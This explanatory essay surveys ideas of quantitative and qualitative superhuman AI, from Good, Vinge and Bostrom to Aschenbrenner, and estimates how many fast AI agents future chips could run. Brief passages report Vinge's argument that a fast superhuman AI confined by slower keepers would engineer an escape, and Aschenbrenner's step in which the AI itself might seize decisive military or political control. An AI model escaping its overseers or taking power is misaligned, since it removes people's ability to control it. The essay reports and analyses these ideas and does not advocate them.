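# Quantitative and qualitative superhuman intelligence: what billions of fast AI minds could accomplish

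## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI could be superhuman, meaning more intelligent than people, in two ways. A quantitatively superhuman AI does the same kinds of thinking as people but surpasses them in number of copies, speed, memory or hours worked. A qualitatively superhuman AI can reach ideas or solve problems that people in practice would not, even with much more time. Some AI researchers expect future systems to be both. They conclude that soon after AI matches people at most mental work, it will take over that work, fit decades of technological progress into years and multiply the growth of the world economy.

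Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. Writers differ widely on how capable an AI must be to count as ASI, and the meaning of the claim depends a good deal on that threshold.

### Models, copies and agents

The systems behind the current form of the claim are mostly large language models, programs that take in and produce text. They handle text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is about 400 tokens. Developers train a model by having computers work through an enormous body of text, and later practice tasks, and adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text and performs tasks well. Running the finished model to get output is called inference.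 Both training and inference use compute, meaning computing power or the amount of calculation done with it. Specialised chips provide most of it.

Training produces a file of numbers. Its owner can load the file onto as many chips as are free and run many instances of it, each on a different task. Each running instance is a copy. A copy becomes an agent when it pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. At each step, it writes a command, the tool returns a result, and the result goes into the next round of inference.

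Software differs most from people in how easily it can be copied. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study from Google DeepMind, traces this difference to our having an AI's full code. An operator can duplicate a system along with its memory, pause it, move it to better hardware and start it again. Copies of the same model can also pool what they learn. Running a second copy of a trained model takes only the compute, whereas a firm that wants a second expert surgeon has to wait for someone to grow up and go through medical school.

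### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

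Good's definition covers any kind of superiority, although Good's comparison of people with the computers of the time suggests a finer distinction. Good wrote that the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and that "man has the advantage in imagination". The conclusion also required the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often leave out. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

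*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, quotes the passage that contains both the condition and the forecast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. His lasting contribution was to distinguish two kinds of superhuman intelligence, which he did while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. Vinge wrote that if you were confined to your house by keepers who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely work out an escape over some years of your time. He called this faster kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity".

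Strong superhumanity would be more than a sped-up human-like mind. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what it would be, but he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would ever produce a human kind of insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

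The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same distinction. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he observed that machines would process information faster than brains, and that each new copy could start with everything its predecessors knew. He added that better architectures and learning algorithms, which he called "qualitative" advantages, were harder to predict and might matter more than processing power and memory. His 2014 book of the same name divided superintelligence into three forms.

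Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do ...", by which he means several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

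A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, a planet with our communication and coordination technology but a million times our population. If there is one scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. A collective can meet this definition without having good judgement. Bostrom points out that it could invent almost anything and still get a few of the biggest questions wrong, with ruinous results.

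Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". No one has observed such a system, so he compares humans with less intelligent animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, yet they have no complex language and little capacity for long-term planning. Some of our advantage must therefore come from how our brains are built. A quality superintelligence would exceed us in quality of intelligence by at least as much as we exceed elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

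Speed and numbers both count as quantitative superiority, but they help with different kinds of tasks. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, written to accompany the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Numbers help when a task splits into parts that people can work on separately, though those people still have to communicate. Speed helps with long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before.

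Bostrom thought quality superintelligence would be the most capable of the three forms, "in some vague sense". Some problems have so many interdependent parts that nobody can solve and check one part separately. Any number of ordinary minds might fail to solve such problems, though Bostrom was less sure that a fast mind would fail. But any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. The forms also overlap, since a collective that integrated its members tightly enough could become a single mind of higher quality.

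### Aschenbrenner's version

The current argument takes its terms from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the decade ahead that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, but by then had left the company and founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called Aschenbrenner "not a disinterested party" and described the essay's view of AGI as a minority one in the industry at the time. That financial interest, which doesn't settle whether the argument is right, has since become much larger. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that the firm's fund grew to $45 billion on leveraged bets on AI hardware, nearly collapsed in July 2026 and survived with $10 billion and its stake in the AI company Anthropic.

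The argument is in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, which opens by quoting Good's definition but ends the quotation just before the condition about docility. Aschenbrenner writes that AI systems at the end of the decade will "of course" be quantitatively superhuman. Hundreds of millions of chips would run billions of copies, each thinking orders of magnitude faster than a person. They could read every paper in every field, learn from one another's experience and work without rest.

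Aschenbrenner considers it more important, though harder to picture, that they would be qualitatively superhuman. His one concrete precedent is move 37, a startling move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. A superintelligence would do something similar in many fields. It would write code that no person could understand even if the system spent decades explaining it, and people would be like high-schoolers stuck on Newtonian physics while it explored quantum mechanics.

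Aschenbrenner then forecasts that automated AI researchers would fit a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. The resulting systems would take over all remaining cognitive work, solve robotics, and produce a twentieth century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. The economy would grow by 30% a year or more, perhaps doubling several times a year, and whoever controls the AI would gain a decisive military advantage. He calls the error bars "extremely large" and allows for delays of a few years at several points.

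### The chain of steps

The claim has eight steps. Each rests on its own assumption, and a person could accept any one step and still doubt the next.

1. Many fast copies. The assumption is that once a developer has trained an AGI, the chips then in existence can run a vast number of copies at human speed or above.
2. Effective joint work. The copies can divide up problems, share results and catch one another's mistakes well enough that more copies keep producing more useful work.
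3. New kinds of ideas. AI systems can arrive at ideas that people would not reach, as well as reaching familiar kinds of ideas sooner.
4. Automated AI research. AI systems can do the whole job of improving AI, and each improvement helps with the next by more than the remaining problems grow harder.
5. Automation of all cognitive work. Systems good enough to do AI research either have the skills for every other kind of mental work or can soon acquire them.
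6. New technologies. A great increase in thinking produces a great increase in working inventions, even where inventors must also run experiments and build things.
7. Robots and rapid growth. Robots can replace human hands cheaply enough that factories can build more factories without waiting for workers.
8. A decisive shift in power. Whoever holds the most advanced AI, or the AI itself, can turn a technological lead into military or political control before others catch up.

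The links are in logical order more than chronological order. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to be among the first jobs AI fully automates. He expects much of the qualitative superiority to come from that research, in a jump like the one from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, starting from systems already as good as expert researchers. So the third link depends on the fourth at least as much as the fourth depends on the third. He also suggests that superhuman hacking alone might disable an adversary's armed forces, so the last link, the step to power, could hold without robots and even if the step to rapid growth failed.

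### Where to set the bar

Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first one will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are superhuman in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. For ASI, they require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must do this across virtually all domains of human activity, which excludes narrow programs like AlphaGo.

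The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, a standard based on human performance would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building an ASI and give it the problem. Bostrom similarly fixed the human side of the comparison at about 2014.

| Term | What the system must beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
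| AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Most cognitive tasks |
| Ultraintelligent machine, in Good | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities |
| ASI, in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks, in about a tenth of the time |
| Strong superintelligence, in Bostrom | All of humanity's combined intellectual capability, by a wide margin | Intellectual capability overall |

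In an earlier scale of AGI levels, published by Morris and colleagues in 2024, a system reaches the top level by outperforming individual experts, which is close to Good's bar. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test they call "human obsolescence", which a system passes if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to what it can do. They set it aside, partly because people would still have to turn an ASI's output into something people find worthwhile.

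Under Good's definition, the sentence "superintelligence will follow AGI within a year" means that one system will outdo the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at novels. That is a strong claim about quality, but a large research institute might still outperform such a system. Under DeepMind's definition, the system has to outperform the institute, but it may do so by having many copies. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and no copy would need to have an idea beyond human reach. Someone who doubts the third link entirely could therefore accept the sentence under DeepMind's definition, but would have to reject it under Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence.

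Fifty thousand experts working for ten years put in 500,000 years of labour. A billion copies running at ordinary human speed would put in two thousand times as much, a billion years of labour, in one year. Even with that much more labour, copies that think like the median person would pass the bar only if a great deal of median thinking can add up to what a field of experts would produce, which is the assumption in the second link.

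The choice of bar also determines which links need the most argument. The DeepMind definition more or less requires that a system can do nearly all cognitive work, so the fifth link would need almost no separate argument, and the debate would be about whether anyone can build such a system and how soon. AGI at the level of the median person is much easier to reach, but someone who starts there has to argue for every later link separately, beginning with how many copies the world's chips could run.

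## How many AI minds could run, and how fast

Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated the size of a future AI workforce, starting from a fleet of tens of millions of chips. Running a chip costs about $1 an hour, and $1 buys about 33,000 tokens, so each chip produces about 33,000 tokens an hour, and thirty million chips produce about a trillion. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the fleet would do as much thinking as nearly 200 million people. Researchers express such results in human-equivalents, each being the amount of AI output that they count as matching one working person.

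The figure of 33,000 tokens corresponds to a price of about $30 per million tokens. This price is used to estimate the chip time each token takes, and it is a poor guide if the seller has a large profit margin. The estimate also assumes that an AGI, which nobody has built, would cost the same to run as a 2024 model. The figure of 6,000 tokens an hour implies that people think at about 75 words a minute, roughly half the pace of ordinary speech. If people think faster than that, the same chips could run fewer human-equivalents.

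Roughly a tenth of the chips that Aschenbrenner assumed could already produce more tokens than his whole fleet. His trillion tokens an hour is about 280 million a second. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that the roughly 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. People still disagree about how many tokens it takes to match one worker's output.

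### How many tokens make a worker

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates in two ways how many tokens OpenAI could generate a day. The first estimate is based on hardware. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used around 44% of it for inference, which allowed about 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could generate roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate is based on usage. ChatGPT sent perhaps 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for business customers, that makes about 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

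Epoch AI worked through three ways of turning those tokens, or the computation behind them, into people.

| Conversion | One person's day | OpenAI's human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens (380 words a minute for eight hours) | 80 million |
| Tokens per completed task | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Brain-equivalent computation | About 10²⁰ operations (a brain running for 24 hours) | About 100,000 |

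The thinking-speed conversion assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. The task conversion avoids this assumption by comparing the tokens GPT-5 uses on a task with the time a person takes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a set of mostly software tasks and knows how long skilled people take on each. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying by eight gives the number of tokens equivalent to a working day. The brain conversion uses computation instead of tokens, dividing OpenAI's computation by 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain.

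These estimates differ by a factor of hundreds. A small part of the gap arises because the brain-based estimate assumes people think around the clock, while the others assume an eight-hour day. Using an eight-hour day raises the brain-based estimate to about 350,000, still more than 200 times lower than the estimate based on thinking speed. The rest of the gap comes from the computation used for each token. At 380 words a minute, a brain processes about eight tokens a second, so it uses around 120 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 uses 200 to 1,200 times fewer.

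The task conversion is the most useful of the three for the larger argument because it measures finished work. But it is biased, because it covers only tasks that the model can complete, and most of those are software tasks. The brain conversion is of little use for understanding today's models. It matters more to someone who suspects that current models need little computation because they are doing something less than human thinking, and that an AI able to do a whole job would need computation closer to a brain's. If so, there would be far fewer copies of the first AGI than the token counts suggest.

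Denain and colleagues combined the thinking-speed and task conversions into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, and about 700 times the combined staff of the leading AI labs, which employed on the order of 10,000 people. It is also less than 1% of the world's working population. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already do. Even if each digital worker could fully replace a human one, 7 million of them would not transform the world economy, though they might transform AI research.

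By the same token counts, GPT-5 did an hour's debugging for $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. Because the difference is so large, the number of copies that could run matters even if the copies are clumsy.

### The chips shipped through 2027

A year later Epoch counted again, this time for the whole world and in a different unit, the agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report by Jason Li, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* An agent is one continuously running session of a model, regardless of how much it gets done, so the count doesn't depend on what a token is worth.

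Li based his estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips the industry can make. This memory sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data very quickly. Li took projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many chips like Nvidia's GB300 they could equip. He then multiplied by the number of agents one such chip can run at once, using tests of real servers and the hourly cost of agent work.

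Between 33 million and 171 million agents using the strongest models could run at once, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. The number depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 million to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run.

A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee. The strongest agents would therefore supply as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million full-time workers, and DeepSeek's agents would supply as many as 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye note that this compares only hours, and doesn't adjust for agents working faster than people or doing bad work. Whether agents can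 do the jobs at all is a separate question about the automation of cognitive work.

Estimates for similar hardware can differ widely depending on whether they count fast AI workers or their human equivalents. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, put the worldwide number of digital employees at only 6.8 million, but credited each with 10 to 100 times a person's output of code and documents. That makes 68 million to 680 million human-equivalents.

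### What the memory is for

Memory, like the number of chips, limits how many sessions can run. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with the context, which is all the text that the session has read and written and can still use.

By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of cache for a context of 8,000 tokens. At the same rate, a context of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory, and the model itself takes up half a terabyte. The remaining memory can hold around 70,000 contexts of 8,000 tokens or about 4,500 of 128,000 tokens.

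In practice, a rack reaches the limit of its throughput before it runs out of memory, and long contexts reduce throughput too. Epoch estimated that the Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request carried 8,000 tokens of context, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens, and 500 million with 128,000. If every session ran at 35 tokens a second, the same chips could serve about 570 million sessions with 8,000 tokens of context, but only 14 million with 128,000.

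Agents are at the demanding end of that range, because an agent has to keep track of the files it has opened, the commands it has tried and their results. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions have come to dominate the traffic on commercial AI servers since late 2025. Chip makers have followed, with NVIDIA (2026) advertising its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with its results on a test of agent workloads. An estimate of the number of copies that assumes short chats will be far too high for a workforce of research agents.

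### Why a single copy has a speed limit

Serial speed is how fast one copy completes steps that must happen in order. A model writes its output one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips read the model's weights from memory and then calculate with them. Reading takes longer than calculating, so serial speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

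Kimi K2.6 consists of a trillion numbers, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 of the slightly older GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model in about 0.87 milliseconds. When the model reads a prompt, all the tokens are there from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them in one pass through memory. Speed is then limited by calculation instead of by reading memory.

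Once the rack has fetched the model's numbers for one session, it can use them for others in almost no extra time. Operators therefore use batching, running many sessions in step and generating one token for each per pass. Epoch AI's simplified formulas give the following speeds for a GB200 rack when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Sessions in the batch | Whole rack, tokens per second | Each session, tokens per second |
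|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 8,700 | 667,000 | 77 |

Increasing the batch from one session to about 870 raises the rack's total output almost 600-fold and slows each session by a third. Beyond that point the processors have no spare capacity, so each added session slows all the others without raising the total. With 25,000 tokens of context, the turning point comes at about 130 sessions.

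Real racks fall well short of this. Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a further delay of about 5 milliseconds per pass. That delay alone limits a session to 200 passes a second. Most providers probably offset part of it with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Good versions roughly triple a batch's output speed.

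In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch found GPT-5.5 running at 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. If people think at 380 words a minute, these models run at about 4 to 7 times human speed. With Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute for human thought, they run at 18 to 36 times human speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected "roughly 10x-100x human speed" in an essay quoted in the LessWrong post *Counting AGIs*. The models have already reached the lower end of that range if Aschenbrenner's figure is right, but not if people think at 380 words a minute.

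Thinking faster than a person also doesn't necessarily mean finishing work faster. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, a copy that had to write them in order would take between 48 minutes and eight hours. By this estimate, the model's advantage in thinking speed disappears because it uses so many more tokens than a person. The estimate is rough, since some models run faster than 35 tokens a second and an agent can do parts of the work in parallel, but it is a reason to distrust speed estimates based on words per minute.

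Tasks that involve clicking through ordinary desktop software are slow for other reasons. According to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people on these tasks and must wait for each window to load. A copy doing this work is no faster than a person and may be slower.

### Trading copies for speed

An operator can make a copy faster by spreading it over more chips, so that each chip has less to read and calculate. But the chips must then exchange partial results at every step, which takes up more of their time and wastes some of their capacity.

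According to the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, an operator can exchange k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. This cuts total output by a factor of k, because the fast copy does k² units of work in the time the k³ copies would together have done k³.

If k is 5, an operator running 100 million copies at 5 times human speed can trade every 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast. That leaves 0.8 million copies, each running at 125 times human speed. Together they do the thinking of 100 million people, a fifth of the 500 million that the original fleet matched.

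Losing four fifths of the output can be worth it when the work has to be done in order. Suppose a line of research would take one person ten years of thinking, with each idea building on the last. A hundred million slower copies could not divide that work among themselves, but one copy running at 125 times human speed would finish it in about a month.

The trade also has physical limits. If human speed is 380 words a minute, 125 times that is about 1,050 tokens a second, or slightly less than a millisecond per token. Epoch's fit includes a 5-millisecond delay per pass, which limits the racks it studied to 200 passes a second. Even if speculative decoding tripled the tokens from each pass, a session would reach only about 600 tokens a second. Reaching the highest speeds that Steinhardt's trade allows in theory would require different hardware.

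Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known forecast of a fast AI workforce, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They set it around the year they then thought most likely, though their median dates were later. In its *Compute Forecast*, a leading company ends 2027 with about a million superintelligent copies running at 50 times human thinking speed. The copies use 6% of the company's compute, mostly on chips designed only for inference.

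The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second. That is about 670 tokens a second, 11 to 22 times the speed of the commercial models in May 2026. A million copies at that speed would think as much as 50 million people, half as much as the fast fleet in the example above. The forecast puts human thought at 600 words a minute, while Epoch used 380 and Aschenbrenner about 75. By Aschenbrenner's figure, the same million copies would run at 400 times human speed.

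### When the work has to wait

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a task that consists of thinking. The overall speedup follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward for computers with many processors. If w is the share of the original time spent waiting, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole task runs 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s) times as fast.

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, including one hour spent waiting for a program to run. An infinitely fast thinker would still have to wait that hour, so the job gets at most ten times faster. The table shows the speed-up when waiting takes up other shares of the job.

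| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 5 times as fast | 50 times | 125 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 34 | 56 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Waiting makes Steinhardt's trade of copies for speed less favourable. If a tenth of the time is spent waiting, going from 5 to 125 times human speed makes each copy only 2.6 times as productive, while the number of copies falls 125-fold. Total output therefore drops by a factor of nearly 50 instead of 5. A sensible operator would limit the loss by lending a waiting copy's processors to other copies, although the waiting copy's KV cache would still take up memory somewhere. Copies could also reduce the waiting, but not eliminate it, by reorganising their work, for instance by running several tests at once instead of one after another. Very fast copies are best suited to work that involves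 little waiting, such as mathematics.

### Falling prices and dearer models

All these counts are for particular models and chips, and both are changing quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in early 2025 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for a small fraction of that. If the number of copies rose as fast as the price fell, a budget that runs 7 million workers would run about 90 million a year later.

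Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality with benchmark scores. Over 2025 and 2026 the adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points, or about half, each year. When the same model was compared from one month to the next, its price fell by only about 10% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data moved the yearly figure by 0.49 log points.

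The two findings may both be right, because they measure the cost of different things. Roodman measures what last year's performance costs today, and by that measure progress is very fast. A customer who always switches to the newest model sees less of that progress, because the newest model does more thinking per task. The first AGI will by definition be a new model, and probably one that thinks at length, so the number of copies that can run when it arrives will be closer to the low estimates.

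How long the number of copies stays low depends on how fast running costs fall. On the chips shipped through 2027, DeepSeek V4 Pro could run in about 40 times as many sessions as Claude Fable 5. A model as good as Fable 5 would become as cheap to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro within about a year and a half if costs fall 13-fold a year, or in about five years if they halve each year. A forecast of billions of AGI-level copies soon after the first one therefore relies on the faster rate.

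### Chips, power and rival uses

The supply of hardware is growing more slowly than prices are falling. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Raw computing power understates the gain for agents, because their speed depends heavily on memory. Li (2026) proposes an index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that also includes memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this index, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

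Chips also need buildings and electricity. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, Aschenbrenner's thirty million chips need 45 gigawatts, about the output of 45 large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI warns that its records track chips shipped, some of which go into service late or never. Li and Bye expect that construction could delay the agents in their estimate.

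Demand was growing faster still in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI found that token use was rising about tenfold a year, and Anthropic was already cutting customers' allowances at peak hours. By October, Li and Bye were instead asking whether there would be enough paying work for all the agents the new chips could run. If only a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, it would have to bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue was on track to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

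A fifth of compute may be a realistic share for inference for customers, because it competes with training and experiments. At that share, about 7 million to 34 million agents could run on the strongest models, rather than 33 million to 171 million. No single developer would have all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

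Some forecasts get around this by looking only at the chips that trained the model. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, if it ran as efficiently. That is 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for about half a million copies at 10 tokens a second each. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, based on similar reasoning.

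Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a developer would use its training cluster to run millions of copies of its AI. A company that wants its AI to improve itself needs those chips to train the next model and to test ideas for it. The objection is weaker against AI 2027's scenario, in which a million copies use 6% of one company's compute and leave the rest for the experiments that those copies would design. A developer whose copies earn more than they cost to run can also rent more chips from other companies, at least until its rivals bid up the price.

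## What many copies can do together

A company that runs ten million copies of a model gets the full benefit only if it can find ten million useful things to do at once. Translating ten million letters is easy to divide, because each copy can take one letter and ignore the rest. Designing an aircraft is harder to divide, because whoever designs the wings needs to know what the engines weigh, and someone has to make all the parts fit.

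### Advantages over human teams

Human organisations spend much of their effort passing knowledge from one person to another. Copying an AI exactly removes most of that work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a developer could put one instance through many lifetimes of simulated practice in a speciality, then start as many copies as the work required.

Copies can also keep learning together. If a thousand identical copies each use their own experience to calculate changes to the model's parameters, the operator can average those changes and apply the result to every copy. But Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of another agent's decisions may lack what a learner needs to make good decisions itself.

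Copies can also communicate faster than people. A human manager can follow the work of only a few people, so large firms have layers of managers, each passing up a summary of what the layer below reported. Today's models can read several books in seconds, so an AI chief executive could in principle read what every worker wrote and answer each one. An organisation of copies could therefore have fewer layers and lose less information between them.

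Human groups also gain from having members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model that differ only in their prompts can gain in the same way. They note that the "specialists" in today's agent teams are often the same general-purpose model with different instructions, and that the teams' gains often come from working in parallel.

### Where the extra labour goes

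Two bakeries can always bake twice as much bread as one, but two research teams may only make the same discovery twice, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing because everyone can already use the first. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this difference. More researchers speed up research only if they can divide it into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

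Identical copies are especially likely to duplicate work, because the same model in the same situation tends to make the same choice. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on one model began writing a game together, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half chose one of two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

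Other labour goes to waste because some steps have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of raising productivity in a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Some pure computation also has to be done in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory to define "inherently serial" problems, in which each step depends on the result of an earlier one and extra processors give little help. Its examples include physical simulations and long chains of decisions.

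Agents can also make mistakes when they combine what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while each fact favouring the better one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. The agents either kept their private facts to themselves or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree.

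Finally, copies may share errors. Suppose three checkers each get one answer in ten wrong. A majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies that always get the same questions wrong. Adding more such copies won't lower that 10%.

### The parallelization penalty

Economists and forecasters often summarise these losses in one formula:

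research pace ∝ L^λ

L is the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) is usually a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the overall speed of research. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number multiplies the speed by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. This shortfall is the parallelization penalty, and it becomes very large when the number of researchers grows many times over.

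| λ | Pace with twice the researchers | Pace with a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 250 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 16,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000,000 times |

With λ at 0.7, a million-fold increase in the number of researchers leaves each one contributing about 1.6% as much as before. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes little difference when a team doubles, but it multiplies the total output of a team that grows a million-fold by 250.

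Nobody knows λ this precisely. Some forecasters of AI progress use 0.7, which is more a judgement than a measurement. It is also unclear how well any figure for human research would apply to copies. When a field grows quickly, the newcomers are on average less able and salaries rise, so extra spending produces less research. Neither would happen with copies, which suggests a higher λ. But rival companies would still repeat one another's work, and the similarity of the copies suggests a lower λ.

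### Trammell's ceiling

At λ = 0.7, a million-fold increase in researchers would fit a year of progress into about 33 minutes. Many of the experiments in a year of AI research take longer than that to run. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore objects that the formula includes diminishing returns but still allows research to go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers.

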